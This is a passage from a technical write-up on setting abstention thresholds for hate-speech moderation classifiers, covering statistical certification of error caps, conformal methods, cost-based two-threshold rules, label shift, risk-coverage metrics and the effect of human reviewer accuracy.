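Only one set of whole-number counts matches the published rates, with 17 of 356 harmful posts wrongly allowed and 28 of 382 acceptable posts wrongly flagged. Wrongly allowing one more harmful post would have raised the false-allow rate to 5.06%, and the search would have rejected that pair of thresholds.

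Seventeen misses in 356 are compatible with a true false-allow rate of up to about 7.1%, at one-sided 95% confidence. The rate on the clean English test posts was 4.0%, so the cap held there, but the development set could not have established that in advance.

The number of misses among n harmful posts follows a binomial distribution. To certify the 5% cap on the miss rate with 95% confidence, a team can allow at most k misses, where k is the largest number for which the probability of k or fewer misses, at a true miss rate of 5%, is at most 0.05.

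| Harmful posts in the sample | Most misses with an observed rate within 5% | Most misses that certify the 5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 356 | 17 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 38 |

With 356 harmful posts, the limit for certification is 10 misses (2.8%). With fewer than 59, certification is impossible even with no misses. On a platform where 5% of posts are harmful, a random sample needs about 1,180 posts to contain 59 harmful ones. Certification therefore requires either more labelling or a higher threshold, which sends more posts to review.

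### Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed-risk algorithm

The limits in the table hold for a threshold that the team fixed before looking at the sample. A team that tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best is more likely to be misled by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's "selection with guaranteed risk" algorithm accounts for this. It takes a target selective risk r*, an acceptable probability of failure δ, and m labelled examples not used to train the classifier.

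1. Sort the examples from least to most confident.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle example, so that the more confident half would go without review.
3. Count the errors among the n examples at or above the threshold, and find the error rate b at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer is δ / k. Here k is log₂ m, rounded up, which is the number of thresholds the algorithm tries.
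4. If b is below r*, move the threshold halfway towards the least confident end of the remaining range. Otherwise, move it halfway towards the other end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the algorithm has tried k thresholds, then return the last one with its value of b.

Written out, step 3 solves this equation for b, where e is the number of errors:

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / k

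The solution is an upper bound on the true error rate, and it fails with probability at most δ / k. Since there are k bounds, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

Suppose there are 5,000 examples, the target is 2% and δ is 0.001. The algorithm tries 13 thresholds. If the most confident 2,500 examples contain 20 errors, the observed error rate is 0.8% and the bound is about 1.7%. That is below 2%, so the algorithm lowers the threshold and next tries the most confident 3,750.

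The halving search can miss a threshold with higher coverage, because the bound on selective risk may not fall steadily as the threshold rises. The bounds remain valid because they hold for every threshold the algorithm tried. A user should still check the final bound, since the published algorithm returns the last threshold even if its bound is above the target.

On the CIFAR-10 images, with δ at 0.001, a target error of 2% gave 84.7% coverage and an error of 1.5% on held-out images, and a target of 5% gave 96.0% coverage and an error of 4.9%. The held-out error stayed below the bound for all six targets that Geifman and El-Yaniv tried. With about 5,000 examples for choosing the threshold, the guarantee reduced coverage only slightly. With a few hundred, it would have reduced coverage much more.

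### Testing many thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other error measures and to rules with several thresholds. For each candidate setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the cap. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true rate were exactly at the cap. The method certifies a candidate if its p-value is small.

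Testing many candidates calls for a correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues searched 40 lower cut-offs and 40 upper ones for their two-threshold rule, or 1,600 pairs. With δ at 0.05, each pair would need a p-value of about 0.00003 or less. A pair could then miss at most three of 356 harmful posts, compared with ten if it had been fixed in advance.

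Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The team decides on an order before looking at the data, tests the candidates one by one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The confidence rule has the advantage of using only one threshold, which gives the candidates a natural order from highest to lowest, because both error rates can only rise as the threshold falls. Each candidate must pass one test for false allows and one for false flags. With a development set like the study's, it passes if it produces at most 10 false allows among the 356 harmful posts and at most 28 false flags among the 382 acceptable ones, however many thresholds the team tries.

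*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the same downward scan for selective risk, using a binomial upper bound. The scan stops the first time the bound exceeds the target, even if the bound would fall back within the target at a lower threshold.

The number of candidate settings can strongly affect whether any can be certified. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a three-way rule for intensive care alarms, with a statistical bound on the share of genuine alarms it silences. With a fine grid of candidate settings, the method certified a setting in only 1 of 15 development folds (different divisions of the same data). First choosing the grid on a separate part of the data raised that to 8 of 15. The rule silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms, below the 5% bound. Nearly half of the folds still had no certified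 setting, so a team using such a method needs a plan for when no setting passes.

### A weaker guarantee that needs less data

Conformal risk control guarantees the error rate only on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that, for an error measure that never rises with the threshold, it is enough to count one extra error. Applied to false allows, the method takes the smallest threshold for which

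(misses + 1) / (harmful posts + 1) ≤ cap

With 356 harmful posts and a cap of 5%, this allows 16 misses. The study's 17 misses would be one too many, since (17 + 1) / (356 + 1) is 5.04%.

The average here is over repeated draws of the development set as well as over new posts, so any single development set can produce a threshold whose true error rate is above the cap. One test, on outlining gut polyps in medical images, set a cap of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. The miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. A platform that sets its threshold once and is accountable for the result would be better off with one of the stricter methods.

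Selective risk doesn't meet the condition on the error measure, and the 2022 paper shows that the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, found a way round this by measuring how stable the choice of threshold is. Remove one example from the data, choose the threshold again, and count how many places it moves in the list of examples sorted by confidence. Let K be the largest such move for any single example. For a target below 50%, the average selective risk exceeds the target by at most

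2 × (1 − target) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where E[K] is the average of K over possible datasets, which a team can estimate by resampling its own data. With 999 examples, a target of 5% and an average K of 3, the excess is at most 0.6 percentage points. K tends to be small if confidence ranks errors well. If the error rate hovers near the target over a long stretch of the list, one example can move the threshold a long way, and the guarantee becomes weak.

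### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees all require the labelled posts and the future posts to come from the same distribution, so a certificate based on clean English posts would not cover code-mixed ones. In the study, the two-threshold rule had a false-flag rate of 7.3% on the clean English development posts and 10.4% on code-mixed versions of the test posts, which is above the 10% cap.

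A change in the share of harmful posts affects the separate error rates less than it affects selective risk. If harmful posts become rarer but otherwise look the same, the false-allow rate doesn't change, because it is measured only on harmful posts. Selective risk can change because it is measured on both classes together.

A guarantee for all posts together can also hide a failure in a small group, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose posts about one identity group make up 10% of harmful posts, and the system wrongly allows 30% of them but only 2% of the rest. The overall false-allow rate is 4.8%, within the 5% cap. Certifying each group separately takes far more data. If 356 harmful posts are spread over the study's 34 identity groups, each group has about ten on average, but certifying a group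 at the 5% cap takes at least 59, even if the system misses none.

### The cost of an untuned threshold

Some teams choose a round number as the threshold. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. It sent an image to a person if the highest class probability was below 0.90, or if the gap between the top two probabilities was below 0.10. They chose these values while developing the prototype, without a systematic search.

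The classifier got 268 of the 270 test images right, but the threshold sent 237 of the 270 (88%) to review and left 33 to be decided automatically. The reviewers would have caught both errors, at almost 120 reviews per error. By Chow's formula, a threshold of 0.90 is right if an error is ten times as bad as a review.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.60 | 14 | 51% | 86% |
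| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 93% | 100% |

The classifier was underconfident, unlike the language models in Hu's benchmark. If its probabilities had been accurate, it would have misclassified about 45 of the 223 images in the middle group, but it misclassified none. Both errors had a confidence below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews. This value was found in hindsight from only two test errors, and a team would have to choose the threshold on separate validation images. Validation images from the same source would probably have shown the same underconfidence and led to a threshold much lower than 0.90.

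The second condition had no effect because if the top class has a probability of at least 0.90, the runner-up has at most 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80.

The high threshold also made the system's reliability harder to demonstrate. All 33 automatic decisions were correct, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is 89.4% to 100%. Without review, the classifier was 99.3% accurate across all 270 images, so the test can't show that the automatic decisions were more reliable than the classifier on its own.

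## One threshold or two

The confidence rule treats posts that score 0.10 and 0.90 alike, because both have a confidence of 0.90. The two-threshold rule has a separate threshold at each end of the scale, so it can send the first post to review and flag the second. This can save a lot of review, but the team has to set a second threshold.

### The confidence rule as a symmetric pair of cuts

Confidence is below t when p and 1 − p are both below t, which is the same as

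1 − t < p < t

The confidence rule is therefore a two-threshold rule with cutoffs equally far from 0.5. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.965, so their rule allows posts that score 0.035 or lower, flags those that score 0.965 or higher, and sends the rest to review.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that Chow's rule for two classes is equivalent to running two classifiers that never abstain. At a threshold of 0.965, one classifier flags only posts that score above 0.965, which makes sense if a wrongful flag is about 28 times as bad as a missed harmful post. The other flags every post that scores above 0.035, which makes sense if a miss is about 28 times as bad as a wrongful flag. If the two agree, the system acts, and if they disagree, the post goes to review. The confidence rule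 forces the two ratios to be equal, which a platform may have no reason to want.

A confidence threshold is a symmetric pair of cuts, so a search over all pairs includes every confidence threshold. On the same tuning data and with the same caps on errors, the best pair never needs more review than the best confidence threshold. It often needs less, because the false-allow rate depends only on the lower cut and the false-flag rate only on the upper one. A team can raise the lower cut as far as the false-allow cap permits and lower the upper cut as far as the false-flag cap permits. A confidence threshold moves both cuts together, so the cap that is harder to meet determines both.

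In the invented development set of ten posts, with caps of 20% on false allows and 40% on false flags, the best confidence threshold was 0.66, which sent two posts to review. Placing both cuts at 0.40 meets the same caps with no review. The system then allows four posts, one of them harmful, and flags six, two of them acceptable. The confidence rule can't produce this result because, without review, it always divides the classes at 0.5.

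Tuning the cuts separately also makes the search smaller. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried 1,600 pairs, but one scan of 40 lower cuts and another of 40 upper cuts would have found an equally good pair. Separate scans also avoid most of the statistical penalty for testing many pairs. A team can test the lower cuts in rising order and the upper cuts in falling order, allowing each scan half of the acceptable probability of failure. With 356 harmful posts, a 5% cap on the miss rate and a 5% chance of failure overall, the lower cut can pass with up to nine misses, instead of the ten allowed for a confidence threshold.

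The cuts are no longer independent if reviewer capacity is fixed, because a wider band at one end leaves less capacity for the other.

### Deriving the cuts from costs

Chow's formula uses one cost for every error. Let A be the cost of a false allow, F the cost of a false flag and R the cost of a review. For a post with score p, allowing it costs p × A on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. If reviewers are always right, review costs R. The cheapest policy is then to

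- allow the post if p < R / A;
- flag it if p > 1 − R / F;
- review it otherwise.

Suppose a false allow costs 20, a false flag 5 and a review 1. The two thresholds are then 1/20 = 0.05 and 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

| Score p | Cost of allowing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 4.85 | 1 | allow |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 1 | review |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 1 | review |
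| 0.75 | 15.00 | 1.25 | 1 | review |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.50 | 1 | flag |

The posts that score 0.10 and 0.90 have the same confidence but need different treatment, so a single confidence threshold is a compromise. If the scores were calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best confidence threshold would be 0.92, at a total cost of 920 per 1,000 posts. The pair of thresholds at 0.05 and 0.80 would reduce the cost to 875 and the number of reviews from 840 to 750. Real scores cluster near the ends, so the saving could be larger or smaller.

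Unequal costs also move the score at which a system without reviewers should switch from allowing to flagging. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* gives this score as F / (A + F), which is 0.20 here. As reviews become more expensive, the review band shrinks towards that score, not towards 0.5. At a review cost of 3, the cuts are 0.15 and 0.40, so the system should flag a post scoring 0.50 without sending it to review. A confidence threshold that sends any posts to review must include those scoring 0.50, where confidence is lowest. Pietraszek showed that review stops being worthwhile once its cost exceeds A × F / (A + F), which is 4 in this example.

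These formulas need calibrated scores. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compared a threshold computed from costs alone with thresholds tuned on labelled data. The computed threshold sent every ticket to review in seven tests of prompted language models, whose confidence signals were weak. Tuned thresholds lowered the estimated cost for all four trained classifiers.

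### Finding the cuts on an ROC curve

An older method sets the cuts without calibrated probabilities. An ROC curve plots the share of harmful posts that a classifier flags against the share of acceptable posts it flags, as the cut moves from 1 down to 0. Each cut is a point on the curve, so a two-threshold rule is two points. Tortorella (2000) chose these points by minimizing cost, and Pietraszek extended the method to cases where reviewing a harmful post costs more or less than reviewing an acceptable one. Those costs might differ if a post stays visible while it waits in the queue.

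When all reviews cost the same, the slope of the curve at the best cuts is

- R / (A − R) × N / P at the lower cut;
- (F − R) / R × N / P at the upper cut.

With costs of 20, 5 and 1, the slopes are 1/19 and 4, each multiplied by N / P, where N is the number of acceptable posts and P the number of harmful ones. The slope at a given score is how common that score is among harmful posts divided by how common it is among acceptable ones. Dividing the slope by N / P gives the odds that a post with that score is harmful. Odds of 1/19 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.05 and 0.80, the same cuts as before. The advantage of the ROC method is that the raw scores only need to rank posts correctly, because the method estimates these odds from labelled posts.

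In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the ROC method as equivalent in theory to Chow's rule with general costs, but cite studies in which the ROC method outperformed Chow's rule on real data. Errors in the estimated probabilities would explain the difference.

Pietraszek tested the method on 15 public datasets with a naive Bayes classifier. In 152 of 180 settings, abstaining significantly reduced the total cost compared with using the best single cut and no abstention. This is good evidence for abstaining when errors have a high cost, but it doesn't measure the benefit of unequal cuts, because the comparison did not include a symmetric confidence threshold.

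### When symmetry is right

Thresholds symmetric around 0.5 are right if both kinds of error are equally bad and the scores are calibrated. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, note that reviewing the posts with scores closest to 0.5 is then the best use of a fixed number of reviews, however the scores are distributed.

The answer changes if the aim is a high F1 score, which ignores correctly allowed posts. Muric and Minton note that the best single cut for F1 is half the F1 score itself, so it can't be above 0.5. Working from the definition of F1, the best review band satisfies

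lower cut × (2 − F1) = (1 − upper cut) × F1

At an F1 of 0.93, the upper cut should be about 1.15 times as far from 1 as the lower cut is from 0, so the two cuts are nearly symmetric. At an F1 of 0.60, the factor is 2.3, so asymmetry matters more for a weak classifier.

Muric and Minton simulated the two-threshold rule with 10,000 scores per run, half from a distribution concentrated near 0 and half from one concentrated near 1. They treated each score as the true probability and assumed that reviewers made no errors. They tried 30 lower and 30 upper thresholds, with 100 runs for each pair. With 20% of items sent to review, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93, and reviewing more items produced progressively smaller gains.

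Under the same assumptions, the classifier would have an F1 of about 0.88 with no review. A symmetric band from 0.176 to 0.824 would also review 20% of items and reach an F1 of 0.93. The simulation therefore shows that reviewing uncertain items raises F1, but a single confidence threshold of 0.824 would have given the same F1 to two decimal places.

Muric and Minton also applied the procedure to their own entity-resolution system, which decides whether two records describe the same thing. The estimated F1 was above 0.985 with less than 3% of pairs sent to review. They had no true labels, so they again assumed the scores were accurate. An overconfident classifier would get a high estimated F1 because the method treats its extreme scores as near-certainties. The result shows that the procedure runs on real scores, as Muric and Minton acknowledge, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

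### Rare harmful posts

Even when harmful posts are rare, symmetric cuts around 0.5 are right if the scores are calibrated on the platform's own posts and only the total number of errors matters. They become a problem when each class has its own error target. In a batch of 1,000 posts with 50 harmful ones, one missed harmful post adds 2 percentage points to the false-allow rate, while one wrongful flag adds about 0.1 points to the false-flag rate. Allowing every post in that batch would give a total error rate of only 5% but a false-allow rate of 100%.

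Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018), in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, point out another problem with measuring confidence by distance from 0.5. If one post in ten is harmful, a calibrated classifier gives a score of 0.1 to a post whose text provides no useful information. Its confidence that the post is harmless is 0.9, so a threshold of 0.85 would allow the post automatically. Such decisions are right nine times out of ten, but they don't help the platform find the harmful posts.

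They tested the effect on a classifier that identifies stretches of DNA active in leukaemia stem cells, with about one positive example for every two negatives. They measured sensitivity, the share of positives found, with the classifier set to label 80% of negatives correctly. Sensitivity was 65% with no abstention. Abstaining on the 30% of examples with scores closest to 0.5 raised it to 71%, while using separate thresholds for the two classes raised it to 79% at the same abstention rate. The separate thresholds were chosen by a search that optimized the target measure, so their advantage reflects both that choice of objective and the freedom to set each threshold separately.

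Guan and colleagues found a larger effect on a dataset of abalone measurements, with 335 examples in the rare class and 3,842 in the common one. They first minimized errors, counting both kinds equally and setting aside at most 30% of all examples. This removed 73% of the rare class and 27% of the common class. The classifier recognized only 26% of the remaining rare examples.

A second method limited abstention to 30% in each class separately. It set aside 28% of the rare examples and recognized 83% of the rest. If reviewers had correctly labelled everything set aside, the first method would have found 80% of the rare class and the second 88%. Guan and colleagues did not compare false alarms, so some of that gain may have come from labelling more of the common class as rare.

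### When the class shares change

Label shift means that the shares of the two classes change while the posts within each class stay the same. A platform can correct calibrated scores for it by adjusting the odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of harmful to acceptable posts / old ratio)

Suppose half of the tuning posts were harmful but only 5% of incoming posts are. The ratio of harmful to harmless posts falls from 1 to 1/19, so a score of 0.80 (odds of 4) is corrected to 0.17. The cost-based cuts of 0.05 and 0.80 still apply to the corrected scores, but they correspond to original scores of 0.50 and 0.987, which are far from symmetric. Even with equal error costs, a confidence threshold of 0.965 on the corrected scores would correspond to original scores of about 0.41 and 0.998.

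Thresholds chosen to keep each of the two error rates under a cap don't need this correction, because label shift changes the review rate but neither error rate.

Correcting the scores but keeping the old tuned cuts can do harm. Alexandari and colleagues trained and tuned a film-review classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, then tested it with twice as many negatives as positives. The table gives sensitivity when 99% of negatives are labelled correctly and 30% of examples are set aside. Without abstention, sensitivity was 36%.

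| Abstention method | Original scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| Separate thresholds for each class | 70% | 59% |

The correction helped the symmetric method but hurt the separate thresholds, probably because the team had tuned them on uncorrected scores. With 15% set aside, the correction helped both. Separate thresholds still did better than distance from 0.5 in every matching comparison on this dataset.

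### The clean English results

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tuned both rules to the same caps, 5% for false allows and 10% for false flags, and applied them to 3,017 clean English posts.

| Rule | Cuts on the score | False-allow rate | False-flag rate | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-threshold | 0.031 and 0.800 | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Confidence | 0.035 and 0.965 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 19.7% |

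The lower cuts and false-allow rates are almost the same, but the upper cuts differ. The confidence rule needed a lower cut of about 0.035 to keep false allows under 5%, and because its cuts are symmetric, its upper cut had to be 0.965. That kept its false-flag rate far below the 10% cap but added about 180 reviews.

If the share of acceptable posts was the same in the test set as in the development set, about 60 of those reviews, or one in three, prevented a wrongful flag. Most of the other 120 went to harmful posts that the two-threshold rule had flagged correctly. The classifier also seems to have been overconfident for scores between 0.800 and 0.965, since about a third of those posts were acceptable.

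Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues call the confidence rule "a stronger single-view baseline" than the two-threshold rule. The clean English results don't support this. Both rules met the caps, and the two-threshold rule needed 30% less review, which the team set out to minimize. Of these two settings, the confidence rule would be the better choice if avoiding one wrongful flag were worth more than about three reviews. But a platform with that preference could also raise the upper threshold of the two-threshold rule. At the same review rate, the best pair of thresholds does at least as well on the tuning data as the confidence rule's symmetric pair. On code-mixed posts, the confidence rule also produced fewer false flags but needed more review, so "stronger" seems to refer to its lower false-flag rate.

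The comparison may understate the advantage of two cuts. The search chose an upper cut of 0.800, the lowest the team tried. On the development set, that cut produced 28 false flags among 382 acceptable posts, while the 10% cap allowed 38. A lower cut could have removed more posts from the review queue without exceeding the cap. The team should have tried lower cuts, going below 0.5 if necessary.

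### The case for one threshold

A single threshold is easier to set when labels are scarce. The platform can match it to reviewer capacity without any labels. With two thresholds, many pairs give the same review rate, and choosing among them takes labelled posts or error costs. A single threshold is also easier to explain, because "a person checks every post the classifier is less than 96.5% sure about" describes the whole policy. It saves less work in monitoring, since the platform still has to track false allows and false flags separately.

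Two cuts can also overfit a small development set. If tuning brings both error rates up to their caps, each has a roughly even chance of exceeding its cap on new posts from the same source, so the chance that at least one does is about three in four. With a single confidence threshold, usually only one rate is that close to its cap.

The problem is worse if one class is rare. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) studied how to minimize abstention with a separate cap on each error rate, as Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did. Their guarantee allows each error rate to exceed its cap by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in that class. If only 37 of the 738 development posts had been harmful, the permitted excess would have been more than four times as large for the false-allow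 rate as for the false-flag rate. A confidence threshold has the same problem when the false-allow cap determines it, because it then depends on the same 37 posts.

Pietraszek's experiments show that tuned thresholds can transfer poorly to new data. When the target was a particular cost reduction, the actual reduction averaged 31% larger than the target, with a standard deviation of 118%. Targeting a particular abstention rate worked better, with an average deviation of 8% and a standard deviation of 19%.

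A platform that knows only how much worse one error is than the other can have unequal cuts with one tuned number. Let k be the cost of a false allow divided by the cost of a false flag. The rule is to review a post if

min(k × p, 1 − p) > s

and otherwise to take the cheaper automatic action. With k = 4 and s = 0.20, the cuts are 0.05 and 0.80, as in the cost example. With k = 1, this is the confidence rule with a threshold of 1 − s. The team can set s from reviewer capacity without labels, although the scores must be calibrated for k to have its intended meaning.

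## Measuring the system with its reviewers

Researchers usually compare confidence scores across all thresholds by plotting a risk-coverage curve. The curve measures only the classifier and leaves out the mistakes reviewers make on the posts sent to them. A platform therefore also needs to measure the accuracy of the classifier and the reviewers together.

### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

The curve plots selective risk against coverage. Each point gives the selective risk from accepting only the test posts on which the classifier is most confident, starting with one post and adding the next most confident each time. The table shows these values for the invented development set of ten posts used to choose a threshold.

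| Posts accepted | Confidence of the last one | Its label | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors ÷ all ten posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.79 | right | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.72 | wrong | 2 | 0.286 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.66 | right | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
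| 9 | 0.59 | wrong | 3 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.54 | wrong | 4 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of the selective-risk column, here 0.189. Lower is better.

Even a perfect ranking, with all four errors at the bottom, would have an AURC of 0.113, because the classifier mislabels 40% of the posts. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtracted this best possible area to get the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is 0.076 here. They wanted a measure that allows comparisons between easy and hard problems. For a large test set with an error rate of r, the best area is approximately

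r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

In their example, a classifier with an error rate of 29% on images in 100 classes, the best area is 0.048.

### What AUGRC corrects

AURC depends heavily on the most confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrote it as a weighted sum of errors. An error in position k of a list of n posts has the weight

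1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n

and AURC is the sum of these weights divided by n. The four errors in the table have weights of 1.10, 0.48, 0.21 and 0.10. The wrongful flag in fourth place therefore accounts for 58% of the area. In first place it would have had a weight of 2.93, about 29 times that of an error in last place.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weighting can reward the wrong system. Suppose a second classifier also makes four errors, in positions 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both classifiers are 60% accurate and rank errors equally well, with 20 of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the correct order. But the second has an AURC of 0.167, compared with 0.189 for the first.

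Traub and colleagues' alternative divides the accepted errors by all posts instead of by the accepted ones, as in the last column of the table. The area under this curve is the AUGRC, with "generalized" added to the name. The column's average is 0.14 for both classifiers, because an error's weight now falls evenly with each position down the list. With a for accuracy and q for the share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order, the area is

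AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

For both classifiers, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. This differs from the average of 0.14 because the average is taken over ten steps, while the formula joins the points with straight lines. The first term is the amount added by imperfect ranking, and the second is the lowest AUGRC possible for a classifier with that accuracy. Improving either accuracy or ranking always lowers AUGRC.

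AURC has no such guarantee. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors, out of the 446 it made, caused the difference. The images it got wrong with such confidence were ambiguous or mislabelled, which should worry anyone who uses AURC on hate speech, where annotators often disagree. E-AURC has the same weakness, and subtracting the best possible area does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

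### Why an area can't replace the operating point

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. A platform, however, picks one coverage level and stays near it. If its reviewers can read 20% of posts, the first classifier in the example makes two errors in eight automatic decisions and the second makes three. The first is better for this platform, although the second has the lower AURC and the two have the same AUGRC.

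Like selective risk, both areas combine missed hate speech and wrongful flags in one number. They are useful for comparing confidence scores during development, but a platform still needs to know the review rate, false-allow rate and false-flag rate at its own threshold.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that one model, Laya, had a competitive Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. But its confidence was poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones, and few cases qualified for automatic handling at high confidence. The study recommends reporting calibration and selective prediction together.

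### From classifier to system

Let A be the model's accuracy on all posts, r the review rate, m the model's accuracy on the reviewed posts and h the reviewers' accuracy on those same posts. The model gets a share A − r × m of all posts right without help, and reviewers add r × h. The total is

system accuracy = A + r × (h − m)

Suppose the model is 90% accurate overall, 20% of posts go to review, and the model would have been right on 70% of those. In a batch of 1,000 posts, the model correctly decides 760 of the 800 it handles alone. The system's overall accuracy then depends on how many of the other 200 the reviewers decide correctly.

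| Reviewer accuracy | Correct after review | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 760 + 200 | 0.96 |
| 85% | 760 + 170 | 0.93 |
| 65% | 760 + 130 | 0.89 |

If reviewers are 65% accurate, the system is less accurate than the classifier alone, and the platform has also paid for 200 reviews. The break-even point is 70%, the model's accuracy on the reviewed posts. Reviewers can fall below the model's overall accuracy of 90% and still help, because the confidence rule sends them the posts on which the model does worst.

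The same correction applies to separate error rates. In the invented batch of 1,000 posts with 200 harmful ones, the system allowed 10 of the harmful posts and sent another 50 to review. If reviewers wrongly allow a fifth of those 50, the share of harmful posts allowed doubles from 5% (10 of 200) to 10% (20 of 200).

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues report automatic errors and review rates but did not measure reviewer accuracy. Their confidence rule sent to review some clean English posts that the two-threshold rule would have decided automatically, about two thirds of them correctly. Reviewing those posts therefore reduces errors only if reviewers decide more than about two thirds of them correctly.

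To measure h, a platform can slip posts with well-established labels into the review queue. The classifier must have low confidence on these posts, since reviewers may do much better on easy ones. With 200 such posts and an observed accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

### Kivlichan and colleagues' simulated moderator

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested a moderation system with limited reviewer capacity. The work is earlier and uses versions of BERT as its classifiers, but it compares review strategies on a large set of real comments.

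The classifiers' training data were comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, written between 2004 and 2015, and 9.6% of them were toxic. The first test used other Wikipedia comments, and the second used comments from about 50 English-language news sites, where about 2.5% of comments were toxic. The second test imitates a platform whose users write about different topics from those in the training data.

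The moderator was simulated and always right. It could read a fixed share of comments, from 0.1% to 20%. Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways to fill that capacity:

- Review by uncertainty starts with the comments whose p(1 − p) is highest, which means lowest confidence first.
- Review by toxicity starts with the comments that have the highest score p, a common practice on platforms.

They defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong, which is 1 − m in the notation above. With a perfect reviewer, system accuracy is therefore the model's accuracy plus the review rate times the review efficiency.

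Choosing comments for review by uncertainty raised efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in the best cases. It also raised the system's AUROC by about 0.01. AUROC, measured here after the moderator's corrections, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. On Wikipedia comments, changing the review order improved AUROC more than any change of model did.

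Review by uncertainty was not more efficient at every review rate. On the news comments, with standard training, review by toxicity became more efficient once the moderator read about 2% of comments. On Wikipedia comments, review by uncertainty caught more errors until the review rate reached 10% to 15%. After these crossovers, system AUROC was still higher with review by uncertainty. System accuracy could not be, because its formula makes it rise with efficiency when the model and review rate are the same.

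If the scores were true probabilities, no review order could catch more errors than lowest confidence first, so the crossover is a sign that the scores are inaccurate. The basic BERT model mislabelled 3.7% of the news comments. Only 2.5% of the comments were toxic, so at least a third of the model's mistakes must have been acceptable comments that it wrongly flagged. Review by toxicity starts with the flagged comments, so it finds these mistakes even when the model was very confident. A two-threshold rule with a higher upper threshold would also find many of them.

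Training with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight, also helped. It reduced the error rate on news comments to 2.1%, and choosing comments for review by toxicity no longer became more efficient than choosing them by uncertainty.

Before any review, averaging ten BERT models raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.974 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.780 to 0.785 on news comments. The ensemble's uncertainty was slightly worse than the single model's at identifying errors. Training one model with focal loss raised AUROC on news comments to 0.801, without the extra computation of running ten models.

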